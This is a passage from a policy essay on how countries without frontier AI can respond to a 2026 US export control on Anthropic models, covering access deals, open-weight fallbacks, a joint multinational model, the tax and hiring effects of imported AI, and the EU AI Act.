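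The government then used an export control, a legal restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the measure as the first export control on specific AI models.

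Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company argued that the method had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. About 100 security professionals wrote in an open letter that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

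It is harder to establish which foreign agencies lost a tool they were already using. SBS's *미토스 수출통제에 한국 '글래스윙' 참여 제동…정부 "파악 중"* reported that KISA and the Korean companies had received permission to use the model but had not started real work with it. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists ENISA among those that lost access, and The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) adds NATO. But The Next Web also describes ENISA as still negotiating a few days before the order. A later Bloomberg report, carried in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), says Anthropic proposed access in late May and then argued with the EU for months about the terms. ENISA therefore probably lost access it had been promised but had not yet received. Some companies kept the older Mythos Preview, but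 only Dragos and Cisco, both American, confirmed this.

Allied governments could do little about it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet when Downing Street asked for a British exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web. The European Commission also went to the White House, since Anthropic could not give the Commission what it wanted.

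On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies based in the United States. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look actively for security risks, coordinate its release procedures with the government and report malicious activity to federal officials. Fable 5 came back worldwide, but foreign institutions had to wait longer for Mythos 5. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but neither ENISA nor Britain's institute had the newer Mythos 5.1.

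OpenAI faced a milder form of the same control. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each approved by the government (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI described the limit as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), although it had acted at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). A Commerce Department centre tested the model, and the administration lifted the limits in early July (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

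### Was it proof of dependence?

The outage can be seen as minor, since it lasted less than three weeks, Americans lost the models too, and everyone could still use Anthropic's older ones. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted little immediate economic harm because hardly any European company could have built its business on such new models. Two weeks later, the same outlet wrote that the loss had severely disrupted European research, which is hard to believe because the models had been available for only three days. The US government has also reversed itself before. In 2025 it began requiring licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later dropped the requirement, as Brookings notes.

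Americans lost access too, but this offers other countries limited reassurance because it was an unintended result of how the service was built. After the order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish their users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If developers install such controls, the next order could leave American customers unaffected, and far fewer people in Washington would have a reason to complain. American organisations also got Mythos 5 back first, while ENISA waited about eleven weeks longer, which suggests that foreign users are more exposed.

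Leicht argues that the order was a response to a domestic security problem and was not aimed at allies. In his account, officials chose export controls because these were the strongest tool available at short notice. If he is right, this was not coercion of the kind Iran's banks experienced, and it is poor evidence that the United States intends to use AI against its allies. Allies would still have reason to worry, because a country can sometimes end deliberate pressure by giving way, but no concession from Seoul would have repaired a safeguard in San Francisco.

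Some of the people who concluded that countries need their own AI also sell it. Sung Kim, who made the case to reporters in Seoul that week, runs Upstage, one of four companies left in a state-backed contest to build South Korea's national models, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. His commercial interest does not make him wrong, and Ha Jung-woo, who took over South Korea's AI strategy council in August, warned that controls on the best models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

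The order did little damage, but it showed that an American official can end an ally's access in an evening. How much a country should spend to protect itself depends on what it would lose if its access were cut off again.

### The frontier premium and its size

The June order cut off access to two new models but left the older ones available. Those affected therefore lost only the advantage the best systems have over cheap or free ones.

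The premium also caps a supplier's power. Let *B* be what a customer gains in a year from the best model and *F* what it would gain from its fallback, before paying for either. A customer cut off from the best model loses *B* − *F* a year, plus the cost of switching. The supplier can't extract more than that, in money or political concessions, on top of what the fallback would cost. Suppose a Portuguese bank gains €10 million a year from the best American model and would gain €9 million from a free one. A threat to cut it off is then worth about €1 million a year. If the free model were useless to the bank, the threat would be worth about €10 million a year.

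The benefit of using the best model instead of a fallback varies a great deal between tasks. A model that summarises hospital letters needs to be accurate enough, and improvements beyond that add little. In a contest, relative quality matters, so a bank's defenders may need a model at least as good as their attackers' model, however good both are. Long tasks also magnify small differences. If the best model got 99% of steps right and the fallback 97%, then on a 50-step task where a single mistake spoils the result, the best model would succeed about 60% of the time and the fallback about 22%. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which narrows the gap.

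The usual measure of the premium is a lag in months. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and the lag differs by subject. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

AISI's work on hacking allows a rough estimate of how a lag in months affects a model's ability. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model *m* months behind can complete tasks only 2^(−*m*/4.7) times as long. That is about 64% as long for a three-month lag and about 17% for a one-year lag, so even a short lag can be a large handicap in a fast-moving field. AISI's doubling time is uncertain, and AI may be improving more slowly at other kinds of work.

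A weaker model can still do much of the work, though. Suppose the best model completes 80% of a software company's coding tasks, and a much cheaper open-weight model completes 60%. If the two mostly succeed at the same tasks, the company could lose the best model and still do about three-quarters of that work with the open-weight one. The remaining quarter may well include the most valuable tasks.

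Public comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, so for most organisations the real gap in the spring of 2026 was wider than any public ranking showed. Permission can also arrive too late to be worth much. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after its release. If Epoch AI's average still held and applied to hacking, a free equivalent would have appeared at about the same time.

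The premium is likely to be small for most office work but is probably large for cyber defence and long technical tasks, where a country also has the most to lose.

### The case for putting deployment first

If a cheaper model is good enough for most uses, a country might do better to focus on using AI well than on which model it can get. RUSI takes this position, and history supports it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained economic leadership in past industrial revolutions by spreading a general technology through their whole economy, rather than by inventing the most. On his account, the United States overtook Britain partly because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and put machine tools into one industry after another, even though Germany had more impressive chemists.

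Deploying AI widely is a good answer to the worry about income. A Spanish manufacturer that uses last year's model in every department will usually gain more than a rival that gives this year's model to ten specialists.

RUSI's advice is a weaker answer to the worry that another government could withdraw access. American factories in 1900 owned their machine tools, and no foreign government could switch them off overnight. The June directive spared the older Claude models, but the next one may not. A hospital that uses an American AI service for its letters, staff rotas and billing would lose more from a wider order than one that has barely started using AI. A country that follows RUSI's advice therefore has more need of an alternative to fall back on.

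### Access agreements

On 18 June, while the models were still suspended, South Korea's science ministry and Anthropic signed a memorandum on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Park and Cha in *앤트로픽 “중단된 미토스 모델, 수일 내 재개될 것”…정부, ‘AI 안전 동맹’ 총력전*. The two sides are to assess the safety of models and AI agents together and quickly share information about software flaws. A warning about a flaw helps even an agency that cannot run the model that found it.

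However, the memorandum does not protect access. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers in June, but its government overruled it. A deal with a company can protect a country only against the company's own decisions. Those decisions can also affect access. The American bank JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff's access to Anthropic's models, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use.

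A promise from the US government would be worth more, but governments rarely give up the right to act on security grounds. Even the main treaty on trade in goods lets members restrict trade to protect what they consider their essential security interests. A broad guarantee of access would almost certainly contain the same exception, which could allow another order like the one in June, since that order relied on national security.

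A narrower promise looks more realistic. On 26 June the US government already had a list of organisations that it trusted with Mythos 5. An ally could ask for its cyber agency, central bank and largest power company to be put on such a list in advance, and in return accept American rules on security and staff vetting. That might have saved ENISA eleven weeks. NATO would be a natural place to negotiate this, and its leaders met in Ankara a week after the controls ended. But Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported before the summit that the official programme would barely mention the subject.

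Leicht would also give American developers a reason of their own to keep allies supplied. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview about middle powers that developers might like to put data centres abroad, partly to escape local opposition and political risk at home. They would do so only where building is quick, and he thinks 18 to 24 months is a realistic benchmark for a large data centre. A developer that ran a tenth of its computing from Norway would have a strong commercial reason to lobby for a Norwegian exemption. The data centre alone would not have helped Norwegians on 12 June, because the order applied to people by nationality, wherever the machines stood.

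### Chokepoints as bargaining power

A few non-frontier states control something that American AI companies need. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) recommends that South Korea become as hard to replace as the Netherlands, where ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few actors control and others cannot easily replace, might deter another government from cutting off AI access to the country that holds it. Trying to use a chokepoint to change how companies build AI would be a separate, more ambitious project.

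Nam (2026) reports in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* that Lim Jong-in of Korea University wants South Korea to use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure a position as a trusted partner. Samsung and SK Hynix are among the largest suppliers of the memory and logic chips that AI hardware needs, and both had invested in Anthropic, but they lost access with everyone else under the June order. This doesn't refute Lim, since South Korea had not tried to bargain with its chips. But it does show that supplying essential chips doesn't protect a country's access when officials are thinking about something else, so any deal would have to be in place before an emergency.

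guywj acknowledges in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML is the hardest test of the idea. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to some older ones. So far the chokepoint has served American policy at least as well as Dutch bargaining. The United States also has leverage over ASML, because the company makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego.

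The United States also has the advantage of speed. Anthropic switched its models off within hours. If ASML stopped shipping machines, existing chip factories would keep running, and a shortage of AI chips might take a year or more to appear. ASML could do harm sooner by refusing to service the machines it has already sold, and a halt in Korean memory chip exports would do harm sooner still. But South Korea would be sacrificing sales to some of its best customers to punish them for something their government did.

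The threat is therefore most believable when several owners make it together and never have to carry it out. guywj proposes a coalition that pools its chokepoints and bargains for access as a group. Washington could then no longer make a small concession to one member and ignore the rest. Nobody has seriously tried this, so it is unclear whether it would work. The many countries that own no chokepoint cannot use this approach.

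### Open-weight models as a fallback

Kenya and Germany can download the same open-weight model, and nobody can recall it once they have. That makes open-weight models the simplest protection against the chokepoint effect. They also reduce the panopticon effect, because requests can stay inside the country.

Running the model is harder than downloading it. A fallback for a national health service needs enough computing power for a normal working day, engineers who know the system, and software that can switch between models. The computing power usually comes from Nvidia chips, which the United States can also restrict. A country that buys its chips early is still better off than one that rents a model, because chips already in a Finnish data centre, for example, keep working after a new export order.

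Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Some governments will not want them in a defence ministry, and a Chinese company that publishes its weights today may stop next year. A downloaded copy would keep working but fall further behind. The Dong-A Ilbo suggests spreading critical work over several models, as the US Department of Defense reportedly does, and adds that South Korea has to spread its risk over countries as well as companies. Using both Anthropic and OpenAI would have helped in mid-June, but it would not protect against an order that covered every American developer.

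South Korea is funding national AI models as an extra safeguard. The government supplies computing power to the four remaining companies and expects to choose two winners by early 2027. Lim doubts that their models can replace the world's leading ones and sees the programme mainly as a way to strengthen the domestic industry. Ha has called for a review of whether the project still serves its original purpose and can narrow the gap with the leading models. A modest national model may still justify a small budget, because the people who built it would know how to adapt and repair a foreign open-weight model in an emergency.

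A fallback that nobody has tried is likely to fail when an organisation needs it. A tax office could test its fallback by switching off its American models for one day every quarter and seeing which work stops. The test would cost little, and the office could use it to measure how much better frontier models do its own work than the fallback does (the frontier premium), which no public ranking can show.

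### Leicht's joint model

None of these measures gives a country the best AI if the United States refuses to provide it. If the premium becomes very large and Washington very unreliable, only having its own frontier system would do that. Leicht reserves "sovereignty theatre" for governments that promise this independence and then fund small research subsidies or second-rate models.

Leicht's alternative is to compete directly with the American companies, using the methods that already work for them. Reed reports Leicht's estimate of the cost as about $500 billion over four years, and Leicht expects it to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. No middle power could afford this alone. He argues that private investors outside the United States could not provide enough money either, so governments would have to pay.

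Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the members most likely to join at short notice. Europe would bring money and industry, but it has no frontier laboratory and lacks the computing power to train a frontier model. Canada would add researchers, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. Leicht would also like Britain, Japan and South Korea to join, for their talent, money and place in the chip supply chain, but he doubts that they would do so reliably, because they depend on American security guarantees. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand would receive offers of cooperation.

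Leicht expects the United States to resist with more than AI policy. It could threaten members over trade or defence, or buy them off one at a time. Britain might find it hard to refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. If each of six members had a 90% chance of staying for four years, and they decided independently, the chance that all six would stay would be only 53%. In practice, one departure would make the next more likely. Leicht proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they cannot easily take back, though he admits that this is politically difficult.

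The price of $125 billion a year is high but not absurd, at about half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which is roughly $25 trillion. If losing the best American models for a year would cost these countries 1% of their output, or $250 billion, the project would pay for itself by sparing them two such years, even before counting any sales. The 18 days of June 2026 cost far less. Building therefore makes financial sense only if a government believes that AI will soon matter far more and that long cut-offs are likely.

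Even then the money might not be enough. Brookings says no coalition of middle powers can match large American companies' spending dollar for dollar, though it also thinks scattered national projects costing a few billion will not change the strategic balance. Leicht himself notes that firms close to the frontier are struggling, and that Elon Musk's xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. The coalition would also have to buy much of its hardware from American suppliers while the American government tried to stop it.

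*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had already set out a joint project seven months before the June order. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. In the most direct reply to Leicht, guywj proposes building the bargaining coalition first. The coalition would need a similar level of political commitment but would cost far less than a frontier model, and the same governments could still build a model together if bargaining failed. The weakness of this plan is delay, since Leicht estimates that two years of unsuccessful bargaining would add about $400 billion to the cost.

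Another, simpler reply to Leicht's charge of theatre is that it applies only to a government that presents a hedge or managed dependency as a sovereign strategy. Finland could keep an open-weight model ready for its hospitals, negotiate a place on an American list of trusted users, and tell its voters that it still depends on the United States. Its hospitals would then keep working in a crisis, though without the best AI.

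A joint model would give Kenya or Peru a third foreign supplier. They would still be customers with no vote on that supplier's terms, but the added competition would make it harder for the United States or China to dictate their own.

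## Income, jobs and tax in countries that import AI

A country can lose money by using foreign AI even if its access is never interrupted. When an accounting firm in Antwerp pays a bookkeeper, the Belgian state collects income tax and social contributions on the wage, and the bookkeeper spends much of the rest in Belgium. If the firm replaces the bookkeeper with an American AI service, part of the money that went to wages goes to the developer and the rest becomes profit for the firm's owners. Belgium, like most rich countries, taxes profit less heavily than wages.

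A country that imports AI can hardly tax the developer. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to European customers largely through Irish companies, so Ireland may collect some tax on those sales while Belgium, for example, collects almost none. Belgium charges value-added tax on imported services, but most businesses can reclaim it.

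### An illustrative calculation

Suppose AI replaces work for which a country's employers used to pay €20 billion a year in wages. Employers now pay €5 billion of that to foreign AI providers and keep €15 billion as extra profit. The state taxes wages at 40% and profit at 25%. It loses €8 billion in tax on wages and gains €3.75 billion in tax on profit, which leaves it €4.25 billion a year worse off.

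The people who lost their jobs will probably find other work. If they earn 60% of their old pay in new jobs, the state gets back €4.8 billion in tax on wages and ends up €0.55 billion better off than before. It breaks even if they earn about 53% of their old pay.

So far the example has assumed that companies declare all of the extra profit at home. A multinational may instead book it in a country with lower taxes, for instance by having its local branch pay a foreign subsidiary for the use of software or a brand. Let *r* be the share of the lost pay that workers earn again, and *s* the share of the extra profit that companies book abroad. In billions of euros, the yearly change in tax revenue is

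−0.40 × 20 × (1 − *r*) + 0.25 × 15 × (1 − *s*)

| | All profit booked at home | Half booked abroad | All booked abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new work (*r* = 0) | −4.25 | −6.13 | −8.00 |
| 60% of pay earned again (*r* = 0.6) | +0.55 | −1.33 | −3.20 |

The small gain in the bottom row disappears if companies book 15% of the profit abroad, or if unemployment benefits cost the state just 7% of the pay that workers permanently lose.

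Most of the loss arises because the state taxes profit at a lower rate than wages. If the AI cost nothing and employers kept the whole €20 billion, the state would still lose €3 billion of the €4.25 billion. Only the other €1.25 billion comes from the payments abroad. A country with its own AI companies would therefore face a similar loss, though it could also tax the developers' profits and salaries.

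The country's total income can also rise while its government runs short of money. Without new jobs, the country loses the €5 billion it pays to foreign providers. If workers earn 60% of their old pay in jobs that would not otherwise have existed, the country is €7 billion better off.

The example leaves out lower prices. If competition forced employers to pass their savings on to customers, households would gain but there would be less profit to tax. In a Banque de France survey, some 7,000 French firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years, moderately fewer jobs and no significant fall in their selling prices (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Those expectations are close to the example's assumptions, although firms are not always good at predicting their competitors' prices.

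### How importing countries could keep most of the gains

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, gives reason to expect that importing countries will keep much of the income from AI. An AI model produces little economic value by itself. It has to be combined with factories, physical labour, experts' know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands, and the owners of these inputs share in the gains. Forethought suggests that the makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the surplus, and that several AI companies selling similar products could push each other's prices down. It adds that most of these inputs are outside the United States. If both points hold, a significant fraction of the gains should go to non-Americans.

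The second point is plausible for now, since the United States accounts for only about a quarter of world output. Forethought gives no evidence for the first, but some exists. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (William Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. But that average covers all kinds of innovation, including many that competitors could copy, and a frontier model is harder to copy than most inventions because training one costs so much.

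Competition between AI developers affects the country's income more than its tax revenue. In the example, if competition cut the bill for AI from €5 billion to €1 billion, the country would keep €4 billion more a year, of which the state would collect only €1 billion. If a single provider dominated and charged €15 billion, the state's loss, before counting any new work, would grow from €4.25 billion to €6.75 billion. The provider could charge that much only if cheaper models were much worse at the job, so a small frontier premium protects incomes as well as access.

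The argument also depends on continued access, which another government can withdraw, and on the complementary inputs staying scarce. Scarcity is the most doubtful condition in the long run, because human physical labour loses value if robots can do it, as does an expert's know-how once a model has learned it. Forethought itself says that superintelligence could leave the United States producing 99% of world output. It offers the argument about surplus only as a hope, and advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and other things that powerful AI will need.

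Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, are more confident. In *The Race Worth Winning*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in February 2026, they argue that middle powers can compete and even lead at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This might work because a Danish company that uses AI to win customers in Germany brings in new income, which can pay for new jobs. A company that uses AI only to cut its wage bill moves existing income from workers to owners. Leicht and Ball's argument depends on the same access and competition as Forethought's, and also on domestic companies adopting AI faster or better than foreign rivals, which not every country can manage at once.

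France shows how uneven the gains from AI could be. Genre and Parpais found that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, but only 31% of those users, or about one in five of all the firms, had seen productivity gains. Banque de France's *An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (2026) used an earlier survey of 4,968 firms in twelve euro-area countries, 625 of them French, and found that French firms had adopted AI significantly less than their peers. Differences in firm size and industry did not explain the gap. French firms were less likely than others to blame a lack of skills and more likely to mention data, privacy and ethics. Countries whose firms had invested more in AI also tended to plan more investment, so the gaps between countries may widen.

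The same survey gives some support to optimists about jobs. According to the Banque de France, firms in manufacturing and services that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, though construction and trade showed no clear pattern. This may simply mean that growing firms have more money to spend on AI.

Within countries, the gains from AI may go mainly to large companies. The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* reports that 57.3% of large enterprises in Ireland were using AI in 2025, compared with 16.8% of small ones. Large companies are usually better placed to book their profits abroad, so a country could adopt AI successfully, as Leicht and Ball recommend, and still have trouble taxing the gains.

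### Young workers in France and Canada

The calculation assumes that AI replaces paid work. Two recent studies, one French and one Canadian, looked for signs of this in countries that mostly import their AI and reached different conclusions.

In *Generative AI*, the French study published on 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues used a language model to rate how far AI could perform or assist the skills needed in more than 1,500 occupations. They compared these ratings with administrative records of hires and contract endings from January 2019 to March 2026. The most exposed group was the top 20% of occupations, according to Acento's *En Francia, la inteligencia artificial ya impacta con fuerza en el empleo*. This group includes translators, journalists and bank clerks, while nurses and childminders are among the least exposed.

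According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and March 2026. The gap of 20.8 percentage points shrank with age, to 3.8 points among workers over 50. Employers do not seem to have switched to temporary contracts, since hires of young people on all types of contract fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in jobs that require physical presence. Permanent hires of young software developers and computer engineers fell by 42%.

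ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the drop in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts over a year. Fewer young people also left their posts, so this does not mean that 75,000 jobs were lost. The number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. If an occupation once hired 1,000 young people a year and lost 1,000, changes of this size would leave it hiring 717 and losing 770, so its number of young workers would fall by only 53 a year. Hiring may have fallen partly because fewer people left and needed replacing.

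Bergeaud and colleagues also compared about 6,000 firms, nearly 600 of which said in early 2026 that they used AI intensively. Hiring of young people at these firms had been weaker than at other firms since 2022, but their total employment had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. French law makes it hard to end permanent contracts, so employers who need fewer people have a reason to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

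The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. Other changes could also have contributed: interest rates rose after 2022, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and remote work spread. The effect of remote work is especially hard to separate from that of AI. Companies with remote staff had to write down their procedures, which may have made the work easier to automate, and they later adopted generative AI faster. The survey also measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the gap in hiring had appeared.

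In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for young workers fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in the jobs AI was most likely to replace. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026, and sorted jobs by whether AI was likely to replace the worker or help them. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports the results for people aged 15 to 29. In jobs with little exposure to AI, their hiring rate fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In the jobs AI was most likely to replace, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left or lost their jobs.

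The French and Canadian results are most similar for coding jobs. The Canadian hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell by about a quarter, from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that this rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic. Overhiring could also explain part of the French fall. Mehdi also mentioned American tariffs and swings in immigration, which make it hard to isolate the effect of AI in Canada.

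Less reassuringly, the Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in occupations highly exposed to AI had increased since 2019, mainly because unemployed workers had more trouble finding such jobs. The rate at which people lost or left jobs stayed about equal in more and less exposed occupations. This looks like the French pattern of slow hiring without extra dismissals, but part of the period came before ChatGPT was released.

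The French and Canadian studies partly disagree because they measured different things. The French study counted permanent hires of people in their twenties, while the Canadian study measured hiring rates for a group that included teenagers with summer jobs. The Canadian study also separated out jobs in which AI is likely to help the worker, whereas the French index combined tasks AI could perform with tasks it could assist. There is not yet a good reason to prefer either result as a guide to other countries. Danish research, which Alliancy also mentions, found that AI was reorganising tasks but detected no average fall in earnings or hours.

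Neither study can settle what happens in the long run. DG Trésor, part of France's finance ministry, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that existing research cannot determine the total effect because too little time has passed and adoption is still modest. It finds that the first redundancies attributed to AI are mainly in finance and IT, but warns that employers sometimes blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. If institutions change slowly, as some researchers expect, a large effect could take many years to appear. Much of the data also comes from work with models far less capable than those now on sale.

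The economic case for planning has another gap. The two studies covered jobs, and neither measured how much money employers were sending to foreign AI providers or where employers booked the profit they kept. The studies therefore provide evidence about *r* in the calculation but almost none about *s*.

### Taxes, training and takeovers

A government could start by finding out how much its companies pay for foreign AI. Companies usually record these payments among other software costs, so a tax authority may not be able to identify them. Asking large employers to report them separately would cost little and give some warning that the tax base was shifting.

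Taxing the payments directly would raise little money. A 3% digital services tax on the €5 billion in the example would bring in €150 million a year, while closing the €4.25 billion gap would take a rate of 85%. The tax could also provoke the US government. Canada dropped its 3% digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first tax payments were due, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it.

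Taxing the extra profit more heavily would raise more, but the rate would have to be 53% to make up for the lost tax on wages if no new work replaced the lost jobs. Companies would then have a stronger reason to book that profit elsewhere. The global minimum tax that more than 130 countries and territories backed in 2021 limits what they can gain by doing so, since it aims to make large multinationals pay at least 15% wherever they book their profits. But in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American groups from the tax's main cross-border rules, which makes it less useful against the companies that matter most here.

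Land and consumption are harder to move, so a state could raise property taxes or rely more on value-added tax, which it collects where the customer lives. But value-added tax also falls on people who have just lost their wages. A government might reasonably wait to raise any of these taxes until it sees wage revenue falling, and meanwhile draft the law and test it under several assumptions about *r* and *s*.

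Getting people back into paid work would improve the budget more than most taxes on AI would. In the example, the state gains €0.8 billion a year for each additional 10% of the lost pay that workers earn again. A retraining programme that achieved this would pay for itself if it cost less than that. It is less certain that programmes can achieve it. Card, Kluve and Weber, in *What Works?* (2018), reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes and found that average effects were close to zero in the first year and became more positive two to three years after people finished. Training was among the programmes that improved most with time. A government that sets up courses only after people have lost their jobs should expect to wait several years for the tax revenue.

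Retraining would also miss many of the people the French study is about, because they have never held the jobs AI might displace them from. Subsidies for first jobs and apprenticeships would suit them better, but these are expensive when employers would have hired most of the people anyway. If a €5,000 subsidy changes one hiring decision in four, each additional hire costs €20,000. That might still be worth paying if people become experts by doing beginners' tasks, since a country that trains too few accountants now may have a shortage of experienced ones in fifteen years. Alliancy notes that this loss of skills is still a theoretical worry that no French result has confirmed.

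Forethought's argument about complementary inputs is a reason to review foreign purchases of industrial assets. If factories and specialised know-how let a country keep its share of the gains, it may regret selling them. Germany debated such a sale in 2016, when the Chinese appliance maker Midea bought the robot manufacturer Kuka, and it tightened its rules on foreign takeovers the following year. Those rules, like most such laws, protect security and public order. A government that wanted to protect future income as well would probably need new powers.

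A government should rarely use its powers over foreign takeovers. A foreign buyer who pays a fair price pays the sellers in advance for future profits, and the country where a factory stands can usually keep taxing its earnings. The country loses out if the sellers do not realise how much AI will raise the value of what they own, or if the buyer moves the machines and know-how abroad. Officials can judge the second risk more easily, and a government can sometimes deal with it by approving the sale on condition that production and research stay where they are.

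A country can also buy assets abroad. Forethought suggests that middle powers invest in leading AI companies once these go public, mainly in exchange for guaranteed access. The shares would also return some of the profit that developers earn from importers. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians would recover part of what they lost if AI moved income from workers to American shareholders. However, the same shares would have lost value in the sell-off of autumn 2026, and most countries have no such fund.

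## Whether countries outside the frontier can affect how AI is built

Norway's wealth fund earns dividends from American AI companies but has almost no say in how they build their models. Many governments would like a say, because AI built abroad would be less likely to cause them harm if developers tested more carefully, reported accidents or moved more slowly. A country outside the frontier can set conditions for selling in its market, offer developers safety research and independent testing, threaten to withhold something they need, or negotiate with the governments that have authority over them.

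Some writers think none of this works and governments should spend their effort elsewhere. Others think the way the United States and China build AI matters so much that trying to change it is the only worthwhile plan.

### Conditions for selling in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to govern foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in a market. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and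 fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a developer with sales of €40 billion a year, €8 billion of them in the EU, the largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion. If the developer put the chance of paying that at one in ten, its expected fine for breaking a rule would be €120 million. It might accept that rather than release a model a month late. Losing the European market would cost it far more, but by shutting the developer out, the Commission would also cut European companies off from a model they use, much as the American order did in June.

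It is disputed whether the EU's rules change what companies do outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides. The EU's data protection law spread because companies rebuilt their systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. By contrast, an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation only for Europeans. However, many of the safety measures the EU asks for apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Both arguments seem right about different rules, since a company can limit a risk report to the EU, but a repair to its model usually benefits every customer. A company can also avoid a rule by withholding a model from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models.

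Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Its safety chapter covers loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction, among other risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code that year. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can choose how.

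The code is detailed but has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues point out that following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the law. Only an official European standard would, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. A 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to extend the code to companies that had not signed it.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

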